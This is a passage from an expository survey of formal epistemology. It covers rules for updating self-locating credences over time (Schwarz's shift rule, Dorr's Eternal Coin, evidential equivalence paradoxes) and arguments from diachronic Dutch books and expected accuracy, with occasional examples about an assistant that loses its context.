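For example, someone who was certain on Sunday that it was Sunday might later have a credence of 0.8 that one day has passed and 0.2 that two have. Shifting her Sunday belief forward gives her a credence of 0.8 that it is Monday and 0.2 that it is Tuesday. This looks sensible, and in simple cases the two approaches agree.

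Schwarz, in *Belief update*, argues that pulling goes wrong when the agent already had opinions about how long the gap would be. A patient about to go into a medically induced coma has a credence of 0.9 that the doctors will wake her after a week and 0.1 that they will wake her after a day. She also knows that her sense of time doesn't work in comas, and that she will wake feeling that only a day or two has passed, however long it has been. When she wakes, this feeling suggests credences of 0.9 in one day, 0.05 in two days and 0.01 in a week.

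A pulling account multiplies her old credence in each kind of world by the probability of the gap that would bring her to the moment of waking. The week worlds get 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the day worlds get 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The rest of her credence goes to times when she wouldn't just have woken up, so conditionalizing on having just woken up removes it. Her credence that she was in the coma for only a day is then 0.09 / 0.099, or about 0.91. A feeling that she knew in advance would be misleading has almost exactly reversed her original opinion.

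On a pushing account, the patient's credence in each world moves to the moment she wakes in that world, which is a week later in the week worlds and a day later in the day worlds. She therefore starts with credence 0.9 that a week has passed and 0.1 that a day has. She feels that little time has passed, but she expected that feeling equally in both cases, so she should remain 0.9 confident that it has been a week.

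Before the coma, the patient's odds were 9 to 1 in favour of a week. Pulling mistakenly multiplies them by 0.01/0.9, as though the feeling were ninety times as probable after a day as after a week. In fact it is equally probable after either, so her odds should stay at 9 to 1.

A defender of pulling might reply that the patient shouldn't take her sense of time at face value, and should instead use everything she knows to reach a considered estimate of 0.9 for a week and 0.1 for a day. But if she puts that estimate into the formula, the week worlds get a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the day worlds get 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. She becomes about 99% confident that it has been a week, because she has counted the same opinion twice. To get the right answer, she would have to use a gap of a week in the week worlds and a day in the day worlds, which is the same as pushing.

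Someone who pushes can still use a reliable inner sense of time as evidence. If the patient would have this feeling after 80% of day-long comas and 20% of week-long ones, the feeling should lower her credence that the coma lasted a week from 0.9 to about 0.69. Schwarz considers it an advantage that evidence about elapsed time needs no separate rule. He also thinks the coma is an extreme version of a common situation, since people who lose track of time often had some idea beforehand of how long they would be occupied.

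### A previous self and an expert

Schwarz suspects that philosophers who prefer pulling do so because they imagine themselves at the later time, holding a record of their earlier credences and wondering how out of date it is. They would then be in much the same position as someone trying to defer to an expert.

You have to translate an expert's self-locating beliefs before you adopt them. If she believes that she is hungry, you should believe that she is hungry, not that you are. If she believes that it is raining where she is, you need independent information about how your location relates to hers before you can tell whether it is raining where you are. That information may conflict with her own opinion. Suppose it seems to you that you are ten metres north of her, and she is confident that nobody is there. You can't adopt all her opinions and also keep your view of where you are. Schwarz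 thinks some distortion of this kind is probably unavoidable with experts.

He argues that updating one's own beliefs is easier, because the credences to update are by definition one's previous ones. A person doesn't have to find these credences, identify their owner, work out independently how she is related to that owner, or decide whether to trust them. She already has them, and the rule describes how they should change as time passes and information comes in.

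Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, uses the same idea to answer a natural objection. Suppose you know your own previous credences and those of two other people whom you consider at least as well informed and rational as you are. Why should yours get special treatment? Schwarz replies that yours matter because they are the starting point of the process that the rule governs, and that you needn't have access to them afterwards. He thinks it is a misunderstanding to read the rule as an instruction to look over three sets of credences and choose your own.

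This is a good answer for an agent whose earlier state develops into its later one. It is much less clear that it helps an agent that has to recover its earlier opinions from a written record, as an assistant does after its context is erased. Such an agent has to find out whose opinions they were and how old they are.

### Other ways to handle beliefs about the time

Schwarz (2017), in *Diachronic Norms for Self-Locating Beliefs*, distinguishes three responses to the failure of conditionalization. Philosophers can deny that beliefs have contents whose truth changes over time, deny that diachronic norms apply to such beliefs, or look for a new norm. The shift rule is only one candidate for the new norm.

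A popular alternative uses ordinary conditionalization only for claims whose truth-value never changes. The agent reduces her evidence to what it implies about the world as a whole, conditionalizes on that, and then locates herself at the point in each remaining world where her evidence is true, without using her earlier beliefs about her location. Schwarz's main objection concerns the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 1/2 in this interpretation and measures a particle that will show M or T, with equal chances if the interpretation is false. When she sees M, she learns that M occurs somewhere. This rules out the ordinary worlds with only T but none of the Everett worlds, so her credence in the interpretation rises to 2/3. Seeing T would have raised it by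 the same amount. She could therefore become nearly certain of the interpretation by repeating the measurement, whatever results she got. The shift rule avoids this because it lets her conditionalize on "I am seeing M", which also excludes the T branches of the Everett worlds.

Darren Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, rejects the popular view that new norms are needed when only time passes. (He is not the Bradley who wrote on radical probabilism.) He argues that in an important range of cases, acquiring a belief about the time should not affect beliefs about matters that don't change. The two-day example fits this, since the shift did not change the credence in any history. Schwarz groups Bradley's account with others that correctly turn yesterday's belief that it is Sunday into today's belief that it is Monday when the agent knows that one night has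 passed. He objects that these accounts don't give satisfactory answers when the agent doesn't know this, as in the example with the undated test.

Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, gives the inner sense of time a larger role and proposes two rules for how it changes an agent's probabilities, and a separate rule for forgetting. His model distinguishes two kinds of shift. An indexical shift moves "now" along a fixed history, as when Monday becomes Tuesday. An objective shift moves the events themselves, so that a birth on 1 January becomes a birth on 4 January. Someone who discovers that her clock is a day slow may need to revise her view of what day it is, of when things happened, or both, and a theory that treated the two shifts as one couldn't describe the difference. The coma case gives reason for caution about any theory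 with a separate rule for the inner sense, because the agent may have expected the same feeling however much time passed.

The more radical opponents think that no norm links earlier self-locating beliefs to later ones, and that the agent's present evidence settles what she should believe about the time. Schwarz reports that he and Meacham don't seem to have convinced anyone that their rule is correct, which he blames on widespread disbelief in any dynamic norms. The coma case gives these opponents little reason to change their minds, because a patient who wakes up remembering the doctors' forecast and that her sense of time is useless after a coma has present evidence that supports a credence of 0.9 that a week has passed. The two sides disagree about a patient who wakes up just as confident but no longer has any evidence that a week has passed.

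## The Eternal Coin: when keeping a credence and basing it on the evidence conflict

The patient who remembers the doctors' forecast reaches the same credence whether she carries her old opinion forward or works out afresh what her evidence supports. In a puzzle about a coin, these two methods lead to different credences, even though the agent has forgotten nothing relevant and hasn't lost track of time.

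Dorr, in *The Eternal Coin* (2010), imagines a fair coin that somebody tosses once a day, with no first toss and no last. The agent has no causal contact with the coin and never gets any evidence about how it lands. Take three propositions:

- H: the coin lands heads today.
- F: the coin lands heads on every future day.
- P: the coin landed heads on every past day.

Dorr considers two views about how confident the agent should be in H given F and in H given P. On HALF, both conditional credences should be 1/2, and on ONE, both should be 1. Dorr argues for ONE, though he admits that it looks like a blatant fallacy and that HALF looks obviously correct.

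### Why one half looks right

The case for HALF uses the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that an agent's credences should match the objective chances it knows about, provided it has no better information. The coin is fair and its tosses are independent, so the chance of heads today is 1/2 however it lands on other days. We are supposing that the whole setup is true, including the coin's fairness, so an endless past run of heads is no reason to suspect bias here, though an agent that actually discovered such a run should suspect it.

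There is a complication. The chance of heads on all of the last n days is 1/2^n, which drops below any positive number as n grows, so the agent's credence in P is 0. So is its credence in F. The ratio definition of conditional credence would then divide by zero. Dorr follows philosophers who treat conditional credence as basic, governed by a rule called the multiplicative axiom:

cr(A given C) = cr(A given B) × cr(B given C), whenever A and C together entail B, and B entails C.

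An agent that accepts such credences can compare two hypotheses of probability zero by asking how likely each is, given that at least one of them is true. HF means "heads today and on every future day", and HP means "heads today and on every past day". Under HALF, HF is half as likely as F, and HP is half as likely as P, because each requires one more head. If the agent also treats P and F as equally likely, its credence in HF given "P or HF" is 1/3, and its credence in F given "HP or F" is 2/3.

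### Three premises and a contradiction

Dorr's main argument has three premises.

UPDATING concerns what happens overnight. Tomorrow, the agent will use "heads today and on every future day" for what it now calls "heads on every future day". It will use "heads on every past day" for what it now calls "heads today and on every past day". Since it learns nothing about the coin in the meantime, it has no reason to change its mind, so its attitudes should reappear in translation:

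- tomorrow's cr(HF given P or HF) = today's cr(F given HP or F)
- tomorrow's cr(P given P or HF) = today's cr(HP given HP or F)

CONSTANCY keeps the same indexical sentences and the same numbers:

- tomorrow's cr(HF given P or HF) = today's cr(HF given P or HF)
- tomorrow's cr(P given P or HF) = today's cr(P given P or HF)

The server example showed that this is usually a bad policy. Dorr defends it by arguing that in ordinary cases the agent's evidence changes with the date. Someone who sees rain today will tomorrow only remember that it rained yesterday, and so should be less confident that it is raining "now". With the coin, the agent's relevant evidence is the same every day, and the same evidence should support the same credences.

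POSITIVITY requires the agent's credences in P and in F, given "P or F", to both be above zero. Otherwise the agent would consider one infinitely more likely than the other. Dorr compares this case to an endless row of houses running east and west, with a coin tossed in each. He thinks it would be crazy to consider heads in every house to the east infinitely more likely than heads in every house to the west, and he sees no reason why time should differ from space.

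With the numbers above, UPDATING requires tomorrow's credence in HF, given "P or HF", to be 2/3, while CONSTANCY requires it to be 1/3. Starting with a different split of credence between P and F doesn't remove the conflict. To see why, let u be cr(P or HF given P or F) and let v be cr(HP or F given P or F). POSITIVITY makes both greater than zero.

1. UPDATING and CONSTANCY together imply that cr(HF given P or HF) = cr(F given HP or F), and that cr(P given P or HF) = cr(HP given HP or F). All four are today's credences.
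2. By the multiplicative axiom, cr(H given F) is cr(HF given P or F) divided by cr(F given P or F). The top of this fraction equals cr(HF given P or HF) × u, and the bottom equals cr(F given HP or F) × v. Step 1 lets the first factors cancel, so cr(H given F) = u/v.
3. In the same way, cr(H given P) is cr(HP given HP or F) × v divided by cr(P given P or HF) × u. The first factors cancel again, so cr(H given P) = v/u.

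Therefore cr(H given F) = 1 / cr(H given P). If either credence were less than 1, the other would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so both must equal 1.

Dorr also has a shorter argument. Suppose the coin lands heads every day from tomorrow, and has landed tails at least once. Then there is a last tails day, which might be today, yesterday or any earlier day. If the agent gives these possibilities equal credence, that credence must be below 1/n for every n, so it is 0, and the agent should be certain of heads today. HALF requires a credence of 1/2 that today is the last tails day, 1/4 that yesterday was, 1/8 for the day before, and so on. These unequal credences look arbitrary, but Dorr puts less weight on this argument because principles of indifference have a bad reputation, which he thinks they deserve.

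### Giving up a premise

Rejecting POSITIVITY is the least promising way to defend HALF. The defender would have to claim that it is irrational for the agent to treat P and F as even roughly comparable in likelihood, and it is hard to see which of the two the agent should have to treat as infinitely more likely. HALF would still not be safe, because if F were infinitely less likely than P, the agent could probably find an unrelated hypothesis Q improbable enough to make "P and Q" comparable with F. Dorr's argument would then work with "P and Q" in place of P, and cr(H given F) would again be 1.

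If the defender rejects CONSTANCY, the odds of HF against P, given that one of them is true, quadruple every day. In the example they are 1 to 2 today, 2 to 1 tomorrow and 8 to 1 the day after. Ten days from now they will be more than 500,000 to 1, and ten days ago they were about 1 to 2,000,000. Yet the agent's evidence about the coin is the same every day. It can work out its current odds only by remembering yesterday's and multiplying by four. Dorr finds this odd because it seems to treat facts about one's own past opinions as evidence about a coin.

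Dorr makes the point clearer with a variant in which you wake every morning knowing the general setup but remembering nothing specific about your past, and then recover your memories at noon. Your morning odds won't vary systematically from day to day, since you have nothing to base a change on. Suppose they were 1 to 1 this morning, and at noon you remember that they were 8 to 1 yesterday afternoon. Dorr doubts that you must now adopt 32 to 1 to stay in harmony with your earlier self. You should conditionalize on what you remember. But you knew all morning that yesterday's opinion, whatever it was, came from no special evidence or insight, so learning what it was shouldn't change your view of the coin.

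Schwarz treats previous credences as a starting point that the agent doesn't have to consult, which helps an agent with an unbroken memory. In the noon case, though, your previous credence is this morning's 1 to 1. If you stay there, a few hours of amnesia have permanently changed your opinion, even though you have recovered every memory. If you return to 32 to 1, you defer to an opinion you had to look up. A defender of UPDATING who keeps HALF has to accept one of these uncomfortable results.

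Dorr's own picture of rationality avoids this difficulty. *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief* (Dorr 2008), a handout from two years earlier, models an ideally rational agent as one that conditionalizes an ur-prior on its evidence at each time. Such an agent never needs to check its past opinions. Dorr expects it to stay in harmony with them because it always applies the same method to its total evidence. He accepts ONE partly because HALF would break this arrangement.

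Rejecting UPDATING creates a different problem. Suppose the agent's odds of HF against P are 1 to 1 every day. On 1 October, it compares the hypothesis that the coin lands heads on every day before 11 October with the hypothesis that it lands heads on the 11th and every day after. The first requires ten more heads than P, so it is 2^10 times less likely than P. The second requires ten fewer than HF, so it is 2^10 times more likely than HF. Given that one of the two is true, the agent favours endless heads from the 11th by about a million to one.

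On 21 October the 11th is ten days in the past, and the same calculation gives odds of a million to one in favour of heads on every day before it. So on 1 October the agent could say that if either hypothesis is true, it is almost certainly the one about the 11th and after, but that in twenty days the agent will be almost certain of the opposite and almost certainly wrong. The agent could add that it won't have forgotten any relevant evidence, lost track of time or become irrational, and that it will be using the same method as now. Dorr thinks no rational person could accept this prediction calmly. He admits he can't say which general principle it violates, because the best-known candidate, van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which ties present credences to expected future ones, faces decisive objections. The prediction still seems a serious problem, because the agent reverses an opinion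 about particular dates, held at odds of a million to one, without having learned anything about the coin.

### Refusing the question

The most radical response Dorr considers is that cr(H given P) and cr(H given F) don't exist. He thinks it would be an overreaction to reject all credences conditional on propositions of probability zero. Conditionalizing on such propositions is useful in the theory of chance, where later chances are earlier chances conditionalized on everything that happened in between. The earlier chance of exactly that history may well have been zero.

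A milder refusal covers only comparisons such as P against F. On the theory of unsharp credences, a set of probability functions represents the agent's state of mind, and the agent has no definite credence where those functions disagree. HALF is then consistent with modified versions of all three premises. For any function in the set with odds of x for HF against P, others have odds of 4x, 16x, x/4, and so on without limit in either direction. Overnight each function's odds move up one place in this series, and the set as a whole stays the same. Dorr objects that nobody has adequately explained how a person with unsharp credences should make decisions, or how such a person would differ from someone who had picked one function from the set. This approach also doesn't answer the argument about the last tails day, because the credences HALF gives there are sharp (1/2, 1/4, 1/8).

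The fullest reply to Dorr, Myrvold's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2014), defends refusal. Myrvold proves Dorr's theorem again in more general terms and describes it as a conflict between two symmetries. Shift invariance means that moving every toss by a day doesn't change the probabilities, and independence means that learning the results of the other tosses doesn't change the probability of today's. He agrees that giving up shift invariance is bizarre for an agent cut off from a truly endless series of tosses. But the setup also stipulates that the tosses are independent, and he considers it no less irrational to give up independence by answering 1.

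Both symmetries hold for every condition with positive probability, and Myrvold advises stopping there. He shows how to extend the probabilities to P and F by taking limits over longer and longer finite stretches around today, which gives the 1/3 and 2/3 used above. But he calls his choice of limit "frankly arbitrary", and it breaks shift invariance.

He gives a simpler example of why such questions may lack answers. Suppose somebody picks a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles, how likely is it to be closer to the equator than to a pole? Half the length of the circle is closer to the equator, which suggests 0.5. But about 71% of the Earth's surface is closer to the equator, and every point lies on some great circle through the poles, which suggests 0.71. The random choice of a point doesn't determine either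 answer.

ONE has a further problem. Suppose that the coin landed heads on every past day but will land tails at some time, today or later. Myrvold shows that on similar assumptions, shift invariance makes the agent certain of heads on each particular day to come, even though the agent remains certain that tails will come up on one of them.

Myrvold accepts Dorr's derivation, but his reply weakens Dorr's complaint that the theory of chance needs these quantities. Myrvold allows that one may, in general, treat the chance of heads today, given a complete history of past tosses, as well defined. But the process fixes those chances except on a collection of histories whose total probability is zero, and "heads on every past day" may belong to that collection. Two theories that differ only there give every event the same probability, and he counts them as one theory. If that is right, an agent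 loses nothing by having no credence in H given P. In the unpublished paper *An Eternal Con*, McCutcheon (2019) criticizes both Dorr's arguments and part of Myrvold's reply.

### Infinitely many coins at once

Infinity can create problems even when no time passes. In *A Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, Builes imagines a room with infinitely many people, each of whom tosses a fair coin without looking at the result. You learn that only finitely many coins landed heads. How confident should you be that yours did?

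One argument leads to a credence of 0 that your coin landed heads. If exactly n of m coins landed heads, your credence should be n/m, which approaches 0 as m grows. So in the infinite room it should be 0 for any finite n, and you don't need to know n to conclude this. Another argument leads to 1/2. Learning that only finitely many of the *other* coins landed heads would give you no evidence about your own. But one coin can't turn a finite number of heads into an infinite one, so "finitely many of the others landed heads" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "finitely many of all the coins landed heads", and learning either should have the same effect on your credence. Builes wants to keep this last principle, which he calls Evidential Equivalence, but he thinks every way of resolving the conflict has serious drawbacks.

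In *Solving a Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, Dorr, Hawthorne and Isaacs argue that if you should have any credence here, it should be 1/2. Suppose your coin is a nickel and the rest are quarters. Each quarter is green on its heads side and blue on its tails side, and the nickel is the other way round. "Finitely many quarters landed heads" is then equivalent to "finitely many quarters landed green". Nothing about the setup favours heads over green, so if finitely many quarters landed heads, you should be as confident that the nickel landed heads as that it landed green. The nickel's green side is tails, so these two credences add up to 1, and each must be 1/2.

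They answer the argument for 0 by dividing up the possibilities differently. Given that exactly n *quarters* landed heads, the nickel's chance is plainly 1/2 for every n, so reasoning of the same form gives 1/2. Inferring that an answer is right overall because it is right for each n is unreliable with conditions of probability zero, so this inference can't support either answer.

Dorr therefore defends the known chance of 1/2 in this paradox and rejects it for the Eternal Coin. The two positions are consistent because an eternal feature, being a nickel, picks out the coin in the room, whereas only the word "today" picks out the toss in his own puzzle. In *The Eternal Coin* he tentatively suggests that the Principal Principle fails for some ways of thinking about a thing. If you use the name "Lucky" for whoever will win a fair lottery, you can be sure that Lucky will win while knowing that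 Lucky's chance is tiny. Perhaps "today" is a similar case. Dorr recognizes that this suggestion is risky, since most of our thoughts about particular objects and times involve something like "today" or "here", and the principle should apply to at least some of them.

Dorr and colleagues are also open to what they call "the easy way out", which is to have no credence at all in such cases. One of their reasons applies well beyond this paradox. Suppose you had zero credence in a claim, and someone you trusted told you it was true. You would have had some slight credence that they might say it falsely, so conditionalizing on their statement would make you certain that they were wrong. It is therefore hard to say how a credence conditional on that claim would affect anything you did.

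### A coin with a last toss

Suppose instead that the coin is tossed once a day for 21 days and today is the eleventh day, with ten tosses before today's and ten after. P now has a probability of 1/1,024 and HF a probability of 1/2,048, so the odds of HF against P are 1 to 2. Tomorrow there will be eleven tosses before that day's and nine after, so the odds will be 2 to 1. On the last day they will be 524,288 to 1.

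This is the same fourfold growth that looked strange before, but here it is unproblematic. The agent can get the right odds each day by counting the tosses on either side, without consulting its past opinions. UPDATING holds, CONSTANCY fails because the agent's evidence about its position has changed, and cr(H given P) is 1/2 by the ordinary ratio definition. It is still 1/2 if the agent doesn't know which of the 21 days it is, as long as its uncertainty about the day is independent of the results. The puzzle arises only if the past and future are equally endless from every day, so that nothing the agent could count changes when a day passes.

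The argument also works only for sequences with a special pattern. Dorr points out that it would lead to contradictions if it worked for every sequence of results. It works for "always heads" because that description stays the same when every result is shifted by a day, and it can work for other repeating patterns. For a typical sequence, which has no such regularity, he sees no reason to depart from 1/2, and he argues that the agent should be certain that the actual sequence is typical.

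Dorr also restricts the agent's evidence. Suppose a gong rings only once in all of history and you have just heard it. Tomorrow your evidence will be that it rang yesterday, so CONSTANCY can fail, and cr(H given F) then depends on how the gong's chances relate to the coin's. The same is true of anything else you notice that might distinguish today from every other day. To exclude such evidence, Dorr supposes that your part of the universe repeats itself for ever, perhaps daily. You would then forget each day's details, but he argues that this doesn't exempt you from UPDATING, because those details were never relevant to the coin.

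In the build server case, unlike the Eternal Coin, a failed test on Thursday never had a probability of zero, and the assistant's evidence had changed by then because the inspection was three days old. Carrying its dated credences forward gives the same answer as starting afresh from its total evidence, so the Eternal Coin is no objection to keeping dated credences about servers.

The question about the noon memories is easier to apply to other cases, because it doesn't depend on infinity or a probability of zero. A person can recover an old opinion about a horse race or a diagnosis, know that it was based on no evidence she lacks now, and wonder whether to give it any weight. Assistants that start every session in the same state are in a similar position whenever they receive a saved opinion without the grounds for it.

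## The case for keeping earlier credences

Defenders of diachronic conservatism hold that an agent should keep its earlier credences unless it learns something it had regarded as relevant to them, because it is a mistake to abandon an opinion for no reason. They argue for this partly from betting and accuracy, and partly from cases where the rival view, evidentialism, seems to give absurd results. Evidentialists hold that an agent's credences at any time should match what its evidence at that time supports.

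### What the principle requires

Schwarz limits the principle to propositions that are certain not to change their truth-value. If an agent's credence in such a proposition A doesn't depend on whether E is about to be true, and the agent then learns only E, its credence in A should stay the same.

On Monday, the assistant has a credence of 0.254 that the server will be broken on Thursday. If all it learns on Wednesday is that the office has changed its coffee supplier, conservatism requires it to keep that credence. If a test fails on Thursday, which the assistant already regarded as relevant evidence, conservatism alone doesn't determine the new credence. The assistant needs conditionalization to get from 0.254 to 0.754. For dated propositions, conditionalization includes conservatism, since cr(A given E) equals cr(A) whenever E is irrelevant to A.

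The proviso excludes Monday's credence of 0.02 that the server is broken "now". An agent can often turn such a belief into one worth keeping, in this case by replacing "now" with the date. In Schwarz's example, someone who on Monday intends to build something can't go on believing "I intend to build it" after finishing the job, but she can go on believing that she either intends or has intended to build it.

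Schwarz calls one special case "Expected News is No News". If an agent knew in advance that it would learn E, learning E shouldn't change its credences in propositions of this kind. He allows for possible exceptions, such as agents that have reason to doubt their own rationality or that acquire new concepts.

### Conservatism about justification

Philosophers also use the word "conservatism" for several older views about what justifies a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* follows a division into three that Vahid proposed in 2004:

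- **Differential conservatism:** a person may keep believing a hypothesis after discovering a rival that fits the evidence equally well.
- **Perseverance conservatism:** a person may keep a belief as long as she has no special reason to give it up.
- **Generation conservatism:** holding a belief gives it some justification.

The last of these has an obvious problem. Christensen imagines tossing a coin that lands out of sight and simply deciding to believe that it landed tails. The decision surely gives him no reason to believe it. Schwarz's principle doesn't imply that it does, because it protects only credences that were rational to begin with, and the rational credence here was 0.5.

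Perseverance conservatism is closer to Schwarz's view. Harman defended it because people forget their evidence and can't be expected to drop every belief whose grounds they have lost. But Harman asks whether such a belief is still justified, whereas Schwarz's principle is about how an agent's credences should change. The principle is also more specific about what counts as a reason to change them, which must be something the agent's earlier credences treated as relevant.

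Keeping a credence is easiest to distinguish from having evidence for it when the evidence permits more than one credence. Suppose the evidence permits either 0.7 or 0.8, and an agent has 0.7. Overnight it gains and loses no relevant evidence. The evidence still permits 0.8, but Schwarz, in *Evidentialism and time-slice epistemology*, thinks the agent should stay at 0.7. He values stability in itself, though he admits that his arguments for this are "at most question-begging". The betting and accuracy arguments are more ambitious.

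### A bet bought and sold back

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the agent makes the bets at different times. Philosophers credit David Lewis with the argument for conditionalization, which is that any agent with a settled plan to update in some other way is vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E. If it learns E, conditionalization requires it to move to 0.8 in H, but it will move to 0.6 instead. A bookmaker who knows this, but otherwise knows nothing the agent doesn't, offers it two bets before it learns whether E is true. The first costs 0.80 and returns 1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. The second costs 0.05 and returns 0.10 if E is true. Both are fair by the agent's current credences. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker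 offers the agent 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if H is true, a price the agent then considers fair.

| | E and H | E and not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet on H at 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Buys the bet on E at 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sells a bet on H at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | no sale |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The agent loses 0.15 if E is true and 0.05 if it is false. Doubling the second bet would make the loss 0.10 either way. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general formula for this loss, which is the credence in E times the gap between the two credences in H, here 0.5 × 0.2. If the agent were going to move to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. If it kept to 0.8, it would buy and sell at the same price and lose nothing.

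The bets are only meant to reveal a fault: the agent has put two different prices on the same thing, although by its own earlier credences nothing it learned justified the change. Some philosophers object that a sensible agent would see the trap and refuse the first bet, but refusing would not remove the fault.

The loss is certain, though, only because the bets on H that the agent buys and sells cancel out, so the same proposition must settle both. Suppose that the assistant sells a bet on "the server is broken now" for 0.02 on Monday and buys a bet on the same sentence for 0.254 on Thursday. The server's state on Monday settles the first bet, and its state on Thursday settles the second. If the server was sound on Monday and is broken on Thursday, the assistant keeps the 0.02, pays 0.254 and collects 1, which leaves it 0.766 better off, so the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit.

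An assistant that keeps its indexical credences can be exploited. On Monday, its credence that the server is broken on Thursday, given a failed test that day, is 0.754. It therefore pays 0.754 for a bet that returns 1 if the server is broken on Thursday and is refunded if the test passes. When the test fails on Thursday, the assistant repeats Monday's credence of 0.155 that "the server is broken now". It knows that today is Thursday, so it sells the bet back for 0.155 and loses about 0.60, whether or not the server is broken. With a small side bet on a failed test, it would also lose if the test passed. The betting argument therefore supports keeping dated credences and counts against keeping indexical ones.

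### Betting against your future self

The same three bets also work against anyone who violates a much less plausible rule, van Fraassen's Reflection principle. It requires that

present cr(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r.

An agent that follows Reflection treats its future self as an expert. Briggs lists several reasons not to. In one example, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who learns that she is about to take it shouldn't become confident that she can fly. In another, an agnostic thinks that studying at a certain university would probably make her believe in God. The expected change in her standards is not evidence that God exists.

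Forgetting causes the same problem. Suppose you are eating spaghetti and are 99% confident of it. You think there is a 50% chance that you will later forget what you ate, remember only that you eat spaghetti at one dinner in ten, and so have a credence of 0.10 that it was spaghetti. Reflection requires your present credence that you are eating spaghetti, conditional on forgetting later, to be 0.10, but it should obviously stay at 0.99.

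A bookmaker can still guarantee that you lose money. You pay 0.99 for a bet on spaghetti, which is refunded if you don't forget, and 0.05 for a bet that returns 0.10 if you forget. If you forget, you sell the first bet back for 0.10. You lose 0.84 if you forget and 0.05 if you don't, even though there was nothing wrong with your beliefs at dinner. So a guaranteed loss doesn't seem to prove that an agent who violates conditionalization is irrational.

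Christensen concludes that beliefs held at different times needn't cohere, any more than the beliefs of two people do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because inference and planning depend on some coherence between earlier and later selves. She distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by testing whether the bets an agent actually accepts lose money in every possibility that the agent's evidence leaves open.

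If you remember the spaghetti after all, you have accepted only the first two bets. Those bets would have gained you 0.06 if you had forgotten, so they don't guarantee a loss if your evidence leaves open that you forgot. Briggs calls this self-doubt. An agent that violates conditionalization and learns that E is false has also accepted only two bets, but its evidence rules out E. It is certain to lose 0.05, so it is incoherent by this test.

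Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test counts too many people as incoherent. An earlier version of the paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*, adds to the dinner example that you will later know what your credence is, perhaps because someone offers you a bet and you notice how you respond. Your evidence then rules out that you have forgotten, and you count as incoherent under the test. But knowing your own credence can't turn harmless self-doubt into incoherence.

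Briggs replied in correspondence that a coherent agent must be certain she will conditionalize. Mahtani considers this too demanding. Someone who works quickly through possible chess moves and gets the right answer might not be certain she reasoned correctly, but that doesn't make her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that philosophers should reject all diachronic Dutch book arguments, including the one for conditionalization.

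Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. On this account the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails, and she leaves open whether the one for conditionalization succeeds. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, replies that her account doesn't undermine the argument for Reflection. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that people who violate Reflection face no sure loss once one considers a wider range of gambling situations.

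Briggs's distinction is still useful even if her test fails, because someone can expect to make a mistake later without making one now. She therefore recommends a weaker principle, Qualified Reflection, under which an agent needs to obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. A Monday assistant that expects a reset lacks this certainty. It knows that a successor without the inspection will reach 0.9 if and only if the test fails, so its own credence that the server is broken on Thursday, given that the successor reaches 0.9, is 0.754. Monday's assistant has better information than its successor, so it has no reason to defer.

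### When pieces of evidence overlap

Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* makes a different objection. The betting argument assumes that the things an agent might learn are mutually exclusive, as "the test passed" and "the test failed" are. Without this assumption, a bookmaker can exploit agents that conditionalize.

In Gallow's example, you are about to examine an object that might be a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and we can suppose that you give each a credence of 1/3. A reliable friend tells you that you will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical. If you learn that it is green, you rule out the blue sphere, and if you learn that it is spherical, you rule out the green cube. Either way, conditionalizing raises your credence in a green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a bet on a green sphere from you for 1/3 beforehand and sell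 it back to you for 1/2 afterwards, so you lose 1/6 for certain.

Gallow thinks this makes the betting argument for the general rule invalid. Suppose two other people share your credences, but one knows she will learn the object's colour and the other knows she will learn its shape. For each of them, the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, so by the argument they must conditionalize. Under the usual form of the rule, the right response depends only on earlier credences and what is learned, so you should respond to "green" or "spherical" as they would. But then you can be exploited, which is irrational according to the argument.

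A defender could restrict conditionalization to evidence of the right kind, or say that you learn more than "it is green". Suppose you learn "I have learned that it is green", and you thought that if it was a green sphere, you were equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. The cube then has a weight of 1/3 and the green sphere 1/6, and no other possibilities remain, so your credence in a green sphere stays at 1/3 and the bookmaker gains nothing. Gallow doubts that people always have this extra evidence, partly because perception is inexact and memories can be false.

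The build server could cause the same problem if a monitoring system messaged the assistant only when a test failed. An assistant that ignored silence would raise its credence from 0.254 to 0.754 after a message but never lower it when no message came. If it knows that the test has run and that the monitoring system works, it should treat silence as evidence of a pass and lower its credence to about 0.036. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use a bet to prove a universal rule, but it does little to weaken the case for keeping credences when the assistant knows what it might learn and can tell what it has learned.

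### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace, in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), defend conditionalization without appealing to bets. They compare updating rules by how good an agent should expect the resulting credences to be, and prove that under certain conditions conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes the credences' expected value.

A simple way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between a credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. In the betting example, the agent has a credence of 0.8 in H given E. If it learns E and adopts a credence of x in H, its expected squared error, judged by its original credences, is

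0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)².

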